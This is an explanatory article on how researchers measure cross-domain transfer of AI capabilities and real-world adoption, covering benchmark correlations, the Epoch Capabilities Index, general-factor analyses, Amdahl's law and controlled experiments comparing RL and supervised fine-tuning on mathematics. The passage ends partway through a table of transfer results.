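# Measuring cross-domain transfer of AI capabilities and the pace of real-world adoption

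## What transfer and adoption mean, and how each is measured

Most forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change working life depend on both cross-domain transfer and adoption. Cross-domain transfer is a change in how well a system performs in one field of tasks, or domain, because of what it learned in another. Adoption is the decision by a person or an organisation to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population. Researchers study transfer mostly with tests and training experiments, and adoption with surveys, sales figures and records of use. Either can increase without the other, because a system can be good at many things and have few users, or be narrow and spread quickly.

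Forecasters face both questions whenever a new system excels at something. One example from November 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from the American company Anthropic, which had a striking result on the robotics benchmark RoboDojo. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems, and in RoboDojo the task is to steer a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from its predecessor's 27.6%. Anthropic claims improvement "even for robotics tasks on which it has never explicitly been trained" in its announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

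The score gives the forecaster little basis for expecting better warehouse robots or predicting when they will arrive. Successive models differ in many ways at once, and a model can do well on an unfamiliar robot task because it practised on other robot tasks, not because of anything it learned about code or language. Results from a simulated arm also don't show when warehouses will adopt robots. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to the same model, concluded in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

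### Three meanings of transfer

People use the word "transfer" for at least three things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

Strictly, cross-domain transfer is the effect of training in one domain on a model's skill in another. A model trained on mathematics may get better at chemistry questions, or it may get worse, because training can overwrite earlier abilities. Researchers call this loss "forgetting", and it is why transfer can be negative.

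In transfer between sites, the task stays the same while the surroundings change. For example, a program that learned to read scans at one hospital moves to another with different scanners and patients, or a driverless taxi moves from a dry city to a snowy one.

"Transfer" also covers follow-on adoption, in which an organisation that has used AI in one area decides to try it in another. For example, a bank that benefited from AI in its call centre may try it in its credit department. The bank has gained confidence, contracts and some practice, but the software may be entirely different, so no capability need have transferred within a model. It is unclear how much that practice helps. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, much of what organisations know is tacit and unwritten. Developers may therefore have to repeat the cycle of trial and correction in each sector,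 and for complex tasks in each organisation.

### What the evidence for transfer can prove

Correlation between benchmark scores is the easiest evidence to collect. Models that rank high on one test mostly rank high on others too. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles such results, warns that few models have scores on both tests in any given pair, and that a wide spread of release dates inflates the correlation. A 2019 model such as GPT-2 XL will rank below a 2025 model such as Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any test, because the later model was developed with far more computing power. This would make scores correlate even if improving one skill never improved another.

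When models improve at everything at once, that is poor evidence of transfer, because it could happen with or without transfer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models with many skills. In the deep world, a jump in coding is a reason to expect a jump in accountancy, even if nobody worked on accountancy. In the contingent world, accountancy improves when somebody pays for training in it.

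Outsiders can partly see what developers pay for. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The grader is usually automatic. For a programming task, it may run the model's code against a set of tests. Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people who work in the business of making RL tasks, and found that the trade is organised by type of work. Suppliers build imitations of Airbnb, a Bloomberg financial terminal and Excel, and write tasks for them, mostly priced at $200 to $2,000 each. Mathematics and coding came first, and office procedures such as filing expense reports are now a major area of growth. One founder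 told them that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities.

In one such case, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that the company trained the model to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting. Better spreadsheets from that model are therefore not evidence that programming skill transferred to finance. None of this proves the contingent view, however. As Epoch AI concedes, developers may be buying specialised material while RL on it also generalises very well. The purchases show that developers do not rely on transfer alone, but not how much transfer they get.

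Measuring transfer requires training a model on one thing and testing it on another. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a design that others can copy. It trained SFT and RL versions of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same set of mathematics problems. The SFT versions imitated full solutions from a stronger model, while the RL version earned reward for correct final answers. The study then tested all of them on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as coding and science questions, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Because the versions share a starting point, a change from the base model's score on instruction-following must come from the mathematics training, apart from measurement noise.

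Experiments of this kind have found transfer, which correlations alone cannot establish. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. In one experiment, it applied RL using only data from the command-line terminal. The terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 within 100 training steps. Scores also rose in three domains excluded from the RL: software engineering (from 52.0 to 63.5), web search (from 20.2 to 32.0), and calls to external tools (from 53.5 to 58.5).

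A transfer matrix shows how training on each task affects performance on the others, which helps reveal how transfer depends on the similarity between tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model separately on each of six negotiation settings and tested every resulting version on all six. The two largest gains outside the training setting were between two games of haggling over a price. Training on the first raised the score on the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised the score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. Training on either of two games about dividing up goods also improved the score on the other, but by less.

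A controlled experiment's result may not hold for other models, training data or tests. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), two base models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, received identical mathematics training, but their performance moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. The models studied are also small. Huan's has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the one in the negotiation study has 4 billion. Only the leading developers can run the same experiment on their largest models, so forecasters have to extrapolate to those from smaller ones.

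Transfer between sites needs a different check, external validation, in which researchers test a finished system on data or at places that played no part in building it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, and so had already spotted the sepsis. More testing on the developer's own records probably would not have exposed this problem. External validation shows whether a system works at the sites in the study, but not whether patients do better, since doctors may ignore a correct alert.

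A field study measures AI's effect on people doing their ordinary work, including the time they spend checking and correcting the system, which benchmarks leave out. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) looked at three benchmarks that imitate paid office work and judged the tasks so self-contained that even high scores would not imply automation of a whole profession. In a later exercise that was closer to real work, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Field studies, however, take months to run, and a result for one year's tools may not hold for the next year's. They also measure a tool together with the habits of the people using it, so a disappointing result may reflect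 either.

### From a capability to its daily use

A capability is something a system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Several events must happen before a capability affects the economy, and each can be dated. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides this path into stages, each with its own measure: benchmarks for methods, studies of user benefit for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the later period when organisations adapt. In medicine and transport, permission to use a system needs to be recorded as a separate stage.

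| Step | Date to record | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A system first passes a stated test | Benchmark results, research papers |
| Product | Customers can first obtain a tool that does the task | Release announcements |
| Permission | A regulator or other authority first allows the use | Approvals, permits |
| Adoption | A stated share of a stated population has started using the tool | Surveys, sales records |
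| Intensive use | The tool handles a stated share of the work | Hours, cases or journeys on record |

The words "a stated share" do a good deal of work here. The first hospital to buy a tool and the thousandth may be ten years apart, and a forecast that does not specify which it means cannot turn out wrong. Adoption and intensive use also give very different pictures of the same moment. In August 2024, by a survey that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but the use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. (The essay's authors expect diffusion to take decades, which others dispute.)

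Subtracting one date from the next gives the length of each gap, but not how much that step delayed adoption. Suppose a regulator takes two years to review an application, and the developer spends the same two years fixing faults that would have kept the product off the market anyway. The permission step lasted two years, but removing the permit requirement would have saved no time. Attributing the delay to the permit requires evidence that a finished product was waiting for approval, or a comparison with a place that required no permit.

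### When AI speeds up only one step

Computer engineers met a version of this problem in the 1960s, when they wanted to know how much faster a program would run if only part of it could use extra processors. Their answer, Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, applies to any process in which AI speeds up one part. Let p be the share of the total time that the affected part took before AI, and s the factor by which AI speeds that part up. The unaffected part still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the affected part now takes p/s. So:

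overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In an invented project of 100 days, analysis takes 30 days and everything else takes 70, so p = 0.3. If AI makes the analysis ten times as fast (s = 10), the analysis takes 3 days and the whole project takes 73, an overall speed-up of 1.37. Even if the analysis took no time, the project would still need 70 days, so no advance in analysis can push the speed-up past 1.43. Halving the other 70 days and leaving the analysis at 30 would cut the project to 65 days, a larger speed-up of 1.54. The other work is the bottleneck, the part whose speed limits the whole project.

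Economists make the same argument about growth. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The article gives the example of research that consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes, where each step depends on the other. In biology, some of what is hard to improve is physical. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) explains that automation cannot shorten the timescales of cell experiments and enzyme reactions, and academic procedure adds further delays.

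A large s is therefore uninformative without p. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, has reported speed-ups of up to fifty times in one selected part of the design process. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, objects that such figures do not show that the time to deliver a chip falls by the same factor.

The formula holds only if the steps run in sequence, none can be skipped, and the amount of work stays fixed. Real projects depart from these conditions. If the 30 days of analysis had run alongside a 70-day wait for a permit, finishing the analysis early would have saved no time, and the formula would overstate the gain. If better analysis lets a laboratory skip an experiment, the formula understates the gain. Faster work at one step can also lengthen another. Wang describes AI agents that generate more chip designs than engineers and testing tools can examine, so fewer changes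 are accepted.

The fixed amount of work is the least realistic of the three conditions. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work, also cites John Gustafson's 1988 counterpoint that people with more processors can take on more problems in the same time. Laboratory robots already work this way. Their advantage comes mainly from running many experiments in parallel, around the clock, and much less from doing any single task faster. A drug company using AI at the design stage might start testing ten times as many candidate molecules each year, though each would still take about as long to reach a patient.

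## Benchmarks that rise together

When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen varied benchmarks. Such tables are now common, but Epoch AI points out that they are odd, because the benchmarks are supposed to measure different things, yet a new model tends to improve on many of them at once. The pattern is so regular that Epoch summarizes each model's capabilities in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

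### How the index works

Epoch AI built the index because a single benchmark soon stops distinguishing between new models. A bad model and a terrible one both score about 0% on a hard test, and a good model and an excellent one both score about 100% on an easy test. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark can only rank the models between these extremes, and that models now pass through this range quickly. The index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale that covers a wider range of ability.

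Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The predicted score is:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

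In the paper's results, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 3.

| Invented benchmark | Difficulty D | GPT-4 (C = 1.60) | GPT-5 (C = 2.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 99% | almost 100% |
| Medium | 2.0 | 23% | 88% |
| Hard | 3.5 | 0.3% | 7% |

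The gap in capability is the same in every row, but it is clear only in the medium benchmark's scores. With a gentler slope of 1, those scores would be 40% and 66%, because the same improvement would be spread over a wider range of models.

A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. That is enough if the benchmarks have enough models in common. The method can then compare two models that took different tests by using other models that took both tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

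Only differences on the scale are meaningful, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives values only to models with at least four benchmark scores.

A single number reproduces the data fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.81, meaning the formula accounts for about 81% of the variation between models. The index also predicts the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, even though task length is not one of its inputs. Its R² with the logarithm of that length was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

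On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability number predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. Epoch now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity to show such gaps. A model with an overall score of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, which means its mathematics results are what you would expect from a model with an overall score of 160.

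### One large dimension and a small one

The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when models rank in the same order on both tests and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The difference between the last two figures would probably be much larger if coding and mathematics were separate skills that developers improved at different times.

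Principal component analysis, another way to examine this agreement, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Epoch's data, the first component accounts for about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly even, so a model that scores high on it does well on most benchmarks. These weights range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

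In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, a single dimension behind much of the variation. Studies of language models have repeatedly found a general factor in benchmark scores, though its size varies a great deal. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance to one factor, across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. But the first such study, by Burnell and colleagues, found three factors in 29 models, and the largest explained only 33% of the variance that the tests shared, according to Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

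These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests and models. Scores on five tests of short questions with checkable answers will probably correlate more strongly than scores on a collection that also includes watching videos and operating a desktop computer. Even when one factor dominates, some pairs of tests can be only weakly correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, which tests hard general knowledge.

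Epoch's second component is much smaller and barely stands out from what random data would produce. It gives positive weight to tests of agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task step by step, such as using a computer or running a factory in the game Factorio. It gives large negative weight to two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models that score highest on the component are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

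### Two explanations for the same scores

The large first component is consistent with both Epoch's "deep" world, where one ability underlies every test, and its "contingent" world, where developers pay to develop each skill separately. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, is a precedent for the contingent world. Early large language models are a precedent for the deep one, since they learned to predict the next word in a mass of barely sorted text and then outdid specialised systems at many language tasks.

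Benchmark scores could rise together because skills transfer across domains, or because developers buy new training data in each field. In the second case, general progress would last only as long as investors and customers kept paying for that data. A skill that developers neglect would help distinguish the two explanations, since it would stall in the second case. But the industry is investing in almost every popular skill, so the available scores include few examples of neglected ones.

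In benchmark scores, progress over time can look just like a common ability. Suppose developers release four generations of models, with three models in each, and coding and legal skill are unrelated. Each generation scores 20 points higher than the last on both skills because the developers bought better training material for both.

| Generation | Coding scores of models A, B, C | Legal scores of models A, B, C |
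|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15, 20, 25 | 23, 14, 23 |
| 2 | 35, 40, 45 | 43, 34, 43 |
| 3 | 55, 60, 65 | 63, 54, 63 |
| 4 | 75, 80, 85 | 83, 74, 83 |

Within any generation, the correlation between coding and law scores is exactly zero, but across all twelve models the ordinary correlation is 0.97 and the rank correlation is 0.95. In a principal component analysis of the two standardised scores, one component would account for 98% of the variance, even though the example includes no general ability.

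Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of time from the scores in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. Of the 421 model configurations with usable scores (one model at two reasoning settings counts as two), the main analysis used the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no fall.

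A prediction test in the same study gives firmer results. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service in a bank. Zhu hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from other information. Release date and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the hidden scores, while the average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%. The general index therefore reflects more than release date and scale, and a model's results on other tests can help a buyer predict how it will do on a new one. Three factors explained slightly more than the average, at 81%, but the average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

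Even among models of the same age, correlated scores don't establish a common ability, because the models also differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them. A larger model with more training in everything will beat a smaller one at coding and at law, whether or not the two skills are related. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted for size on an older leaderboard, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation may reflect a common ability, or some companies may be better than others at every part of developing models.

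The Claude component is the best evidence in the benchmark scores that abilities are separate. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. If the component is real, it rules out the purest version of the deep world, in which a developer can only raise all abilities together. There could still be a great deal of transfer, because the dimension that all the models share is much larger than the Claude component.

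Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual task that no developer has trained for and checking whether the results follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. The choice of tests may also be biased, since a benchmark that the best models fail attracts more attention than one where they perform as expected. Controlled training experiments avoid both problems, but researchers can run them only on models they can train themselves.

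The general factor gives forecasters good reason to expect next year's models to be better at accountancy, but much weaker reason to think that gains in coding will cause the improvement. The difference matters when coding improves unusually fast, or when developers stop funding work on accountancy.

### Measuring what a task demands

A single index can't explain why a model passes one test and fails another that looks similar. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ADeLe, a method that scores each question on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by following written instructions, and its ratings agreed well with those of a human panel. The researchers gave the questions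 to 15 models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

A small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demand only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model answered 90.5% of GSM8K correctly. The hard version of OlymMATH is also meant to test mathematical reasoning, but its demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model got 13.3%. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH, yet the model did slightly worse on it (59.1% against 61.8%) because GPQA also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

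The profiles also show that some abilities improve together. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at quantitative and logical reasoning, at identifying relevant information, and at understanding what other people know or believe. The last gain looks like transfer from mathematics and coding to social understanding, but Zhou and colleagues cautioned in their 2025 preprint that it rests on only about 300 questions. The comparison is also between finished models, which differ in more than their reasoning training.

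Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate from the ratings whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. They scored the program by AUROC, the probability that it gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had never seen and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the question matched the program on familiar tasks but scored lower, at 0.79, on new ones.

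Those are good results, but the decline matters for forecasting. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the profile as a way to predict how models will perform on "any tasks", but accuracy was lowest on the least familiar ones. The method also covers only text, and the battery has few questions hard enough to challenge the best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1. Because the method rates single questions, it leaves out most of what makes a week of office work difficult.

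A single scale also works poorly for comparing models with people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single capability number cannot rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other. A 2026 extension of the index therefore estimates four abilities for every test-taker, including groups of people ranging from average adults to committees of experts: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work, and the question-answering of older benchmarks. In data up to August 2026, the best models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge and below the expert groups on abstract puzzles.

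The four axes predict left-out scores better than one axis does, but they are less reliable than this suggests. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and at first repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the analysts added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. The comparison does show that a general factor is specific to a particular population of test-takers. Tests that rise together among language models need not do so among people, so a model's science score is a poor guide to whether it can do the other things that a human scientist can.

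### A forecast from general measures

If models improve at most things together, a general measure should help predict results in a particular domain. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* made such predictions in February 2025 for coding, cybersecurity and AI research engineering. It distinguished low from high elicitation, meaning the effort people put into tools and instructions to get the best performance from a model.

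| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | When it expected a very strong result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 54% with low elicitation, 87% with high | 90% around March 2026, with high elicitation |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% with low elicitation, 66% with high | 90% around December 2026, with high elicitation |
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline | 1 around December 2026 |

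The 95% intervals around those later dates were wide, running from October 2025 to September 2027 for 90% on SWE-bench Verified and from April 2026 to April 2029 for Cybench. The forecast also left out any large increase in the compute a model uses while working on a task, which could have raised scores.

The two coding forecasts are 33 points apart, which shows how much a general measure leaves unpredicted. Much of the outcome depends on what engineers build around the model, and that work is often specific to the domain. The gap also makes the forecasts hard to check. A coding score of 75% in January 2026 would have beaten the low forecast by 21 points and missed the high one by 12. Published results generally come from different set-ups, as Ho and colleagues note of their own outside data, so a headline score has to be matched to a level of effort before it can count towards the forecasts'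 track record.

An accurate coding forecast would have helped anyone planning for 2026, but it would have been consistent with either a contingent or a deep general factor, because developers were already spending heavily on training in coding. A forecast for a domain they had ignored would be a harder test of the general factor.

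## Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Many controlled experiments on transfer train a model on mathematics because a program can check the final answers. If the deep explanation of benchmark scores is right, this training should also improve the model's performance in other subjects. In small open models, performance improves in some subjects and gets worse in others, depending on how the model learned the mathematics and what it could already do.

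### Learning by trial and learning by imitation

Huan and colleagues first audited more than 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that developers had already trained to reason. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other domains. A reasoning version of Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 63.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from 8.3% for the model it was built on. On a test of following instructions, the score fell from 81.8% to 24.7%. The published breakdown covers nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and six trained with reinforcement learning (RL). On tasks that need little reasoning, the average score fell for all nine SFT models and rose for five of the six RL models.

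The audited models also differed in their starting points and training data, so the audit can't show that the training method caused the difference. The controlled comparison on Qwen3-14B, which used about 47,000 mathematics problems, was run for this reason. The table gives scores in per cent from the July 2025 version of the paper. The SFT column is for the model version that reasons at length before answering.

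| Group | Test | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| | MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| | LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| | HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
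| Little reasoning | CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| | HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two methods produced similar gains on three of the four mathematics tests. Outside mathematics, RL raised all eight scores and SFT lowered six of them.

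### The trouble with relative gains

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a single number, the Transferability Index. It uses relative gains, meaning the change in a score divided by the starting score, so a rise from 20% to 30% is a relative gain of 50%.

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 100 would mean the other group improved as much as mathematics, relative to where each started. If mathematics improved, a negative index means the other group got worse.

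For the RL model, the scores in the table give an average relative gain of 176% in mathematics and 148% on the other reasoning tests, so the index is about 84 (the paper prints 79.6). Most of this apparently near-complete transfer comes from ACPBench, where the base score was so low that the rise to 65.4% is a relative gain of 511%. The gains on the other three tests were 35%, 37% and 7%, and without ACPBench the index falls to about 15.

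The SFT model's index, calculated the same way, is 86, slightly above the RL model's, although SFT had made the model worse at coding and at healthcare questions. Without ACPBench, its index is just below zero. A second SFT version, which answers without the long reasoning, has an index of about 740 because the calculation divides by the gain in mathematics, which was only 18% on average.

The base model's score of 10.7% on ACPBench is probably a poor measure of its ability to plan. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, an October 2026 study from the University of California, Berkeley, tested the same base model under a different protocol and got 54.3%. A base model has only learned to continue text, so some of the rise that Huan and colleagues measured may come from learning to give answers that a grader can read. The Berkeley study also repeated the RL training with nearly the same problems.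 Its scores on the same four reasoning tests give an index of about 20, though one of the study's four mathematics tests was different.

Percentage points are a safer measure here. With ACPBench excluded, RL raised the average on the other reasoning tests by about 10 points, while SFT raised it by only 1. RL's gain in mathematics was 26 points. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the average rose from 46% to 53% with RL and fell to 21% with SFT. RL still did much better than SFT, but much less of its gain in mathematics carried over than the index suggests.

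### Lost knowledge or bad habits

HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. The SFT model got 2.3%, a score too low to be explained by forgotten facts. More likely, the model rarely gave an answer the grader could use. In one published example, the two trained models had to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email. The RL model did both. The SFT model discussed the task repetitively for more than 3,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) without producing the email.

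The cause of a model's poor performance outside its training domain matters for forecasting, because further training may correct a habit more easily than it can supply missing knowledge. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tested models repeatedly during SFT and found that reasoning outside the training domain first improved and then deteriorated. Subsequent RL mainly restored what SFT had damaged, and only when the SFT had stayed within certain limits. The best results outside the training domain often came early in SFT, so a study that tests only the finished model may overstate the harm that SFT necessarily causes.

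In a later version of their paper, for ICML 2026, Huan and colleagues attribute transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers, and no longer treat the choice between RL and SFT as the main cause. Thinking Machines, an AI company, explains in *On-Policy Distillation* that a model trained this way learns more directly to avoid its own mistakes. RL is on-policy, although its reward shows only that an answer was wrong, not where the error occurred. Ordinary SFT uses answers from another source. According to the revised paper, on-policy training helps transfer whether the feedback comes from RL or from supervised learning.

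The explanation fits how little RL changed the model's choice of words. Huan and colleagues took each token the trained models produced and checked its place in the base model's ranking of likely next tokens. The average shift was about one place for the RL model and more than ten for the second SFT version. However, some of the difference could come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model and was fifty times as high in the SFT runs as in RL.

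Keeping old skills is also a lower standard than gaining new ones. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared models trained only on mathematics and found that RL preserved a more even mix of skills than SFT did, but that absolute gains outside mathematics were limited.

### Which subjects help which

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about RL in *Breaking Barriers*. They used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open-weight RL models with the model each was trained from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains covered by the RL training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other domains.

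Since those models had been trained in different ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a single 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on coding and one on subjects that depend on knowledge, using 40,000 problems for each. Training on mathematics improved performance in coding, and vice versa, but neither kind of training helped much with law, finance or medicine. They attributed this to the structure of the reasoning. A proof or a program proceeds by definite steps, whereas a legal question may involve interpreting a long document and weighing conflicting evidence. The pattern held when they changed the RL algorithm, trained for longer or started from a different model.

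Similarity between tasks can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, training would transfer equally well in both directions. Training on the knowledge-based subjects did help with mathematics and coding, even though it helped little with other knowledge-based subjects.

The starting models may explain why these results are less encouraging than those of Huan and colleagues. Hu and colleagues mostly picked models that could already follow basic instructions, and the one they trained had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Such a model has less to gain from learning how to present an answer, so more of any improvement should come from better reasoning.

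*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance. The researchers used RL to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" riddles, in which the solver works out who is lying, and the puzzles came from a separate collection. The table shows the percentage-point change in each test score from the start to the end of training.

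| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

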